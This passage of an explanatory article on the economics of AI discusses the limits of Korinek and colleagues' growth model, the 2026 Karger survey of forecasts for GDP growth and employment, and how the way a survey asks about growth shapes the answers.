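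Research contributes surprisingly little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The model keeps research at the same share of GDP, so AI raises research only as much as it raises GDP, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. This doesn't show that AI research done by AI is unimportant, because Korinek and colleagues assume improvements in AI rather than explain them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that recursively improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technology.

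New tasks also have a limited role in the model. Only people perform them, and they restore some of the work lost to automation without raising productivity. If an AI system found a valuable new task and did it from the start, the model could therefore include this only through different assumptions about how much work AI does or how well it does it. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could raise growth, and falling demand, which could lower it.

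Falling demand would matter most in the extreme scenario, where total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI and income from capital is 81% higher. Demand would keep up with output only if the owners of capital spent or invested nearly all the gains. The losses would also be very uneven, with almost 18% of workers from office and professional jobs unemployed. A transfer worth about 9% of GDP would restore that group's income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off, but no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

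### What economists, technologists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. That is above the 2% in typical medium-term forecasts but far below what Amodei has suggested.

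On average, the economists surveyed gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate case, AI can handle almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. The definition required AI to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

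Even with rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5%, and the experts as a whole expected around 4%. They also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. Economists who forecast little change cited slow adoption, an aging population, policy responses, possible infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

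A growth rate of 4% seems low for an economy in which machines are better than people at most tasks and cost no more. Cheap, capable robots could build more robots, which is how Jones and Tonetti's model produces runaway growth once machines do everything. The experts may be right that the remaining human tasks, politics and slow investment would prevent runaway growth. They may also have struggled to imagine such an unfamiliar economy and stayed close to the growth rates they knew.

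The way a survey asks about growth may also affect the answer. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, and about a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied 10% or more. When Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly, the forecast was only 2.5%. The surveys took place at different times, but people may also expect a lot from AI without working out what that would mean for GDP, or their direct forecasts may allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

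People who use AI for research have higher expectations of its ability to work alone. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, about 40% of researchers who actively use AI expected models to carry out entire research projects without human direction by 2030. These researchers know the tools well, but they may be more enthusiastic than colleagues who don't use them.

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so more impressive AI systems may not bring their forecasts much closer together. To narrow the differences, researchers would need evidence of how much output rises, and what holds it back, in companies or industries that already use very capable AI.
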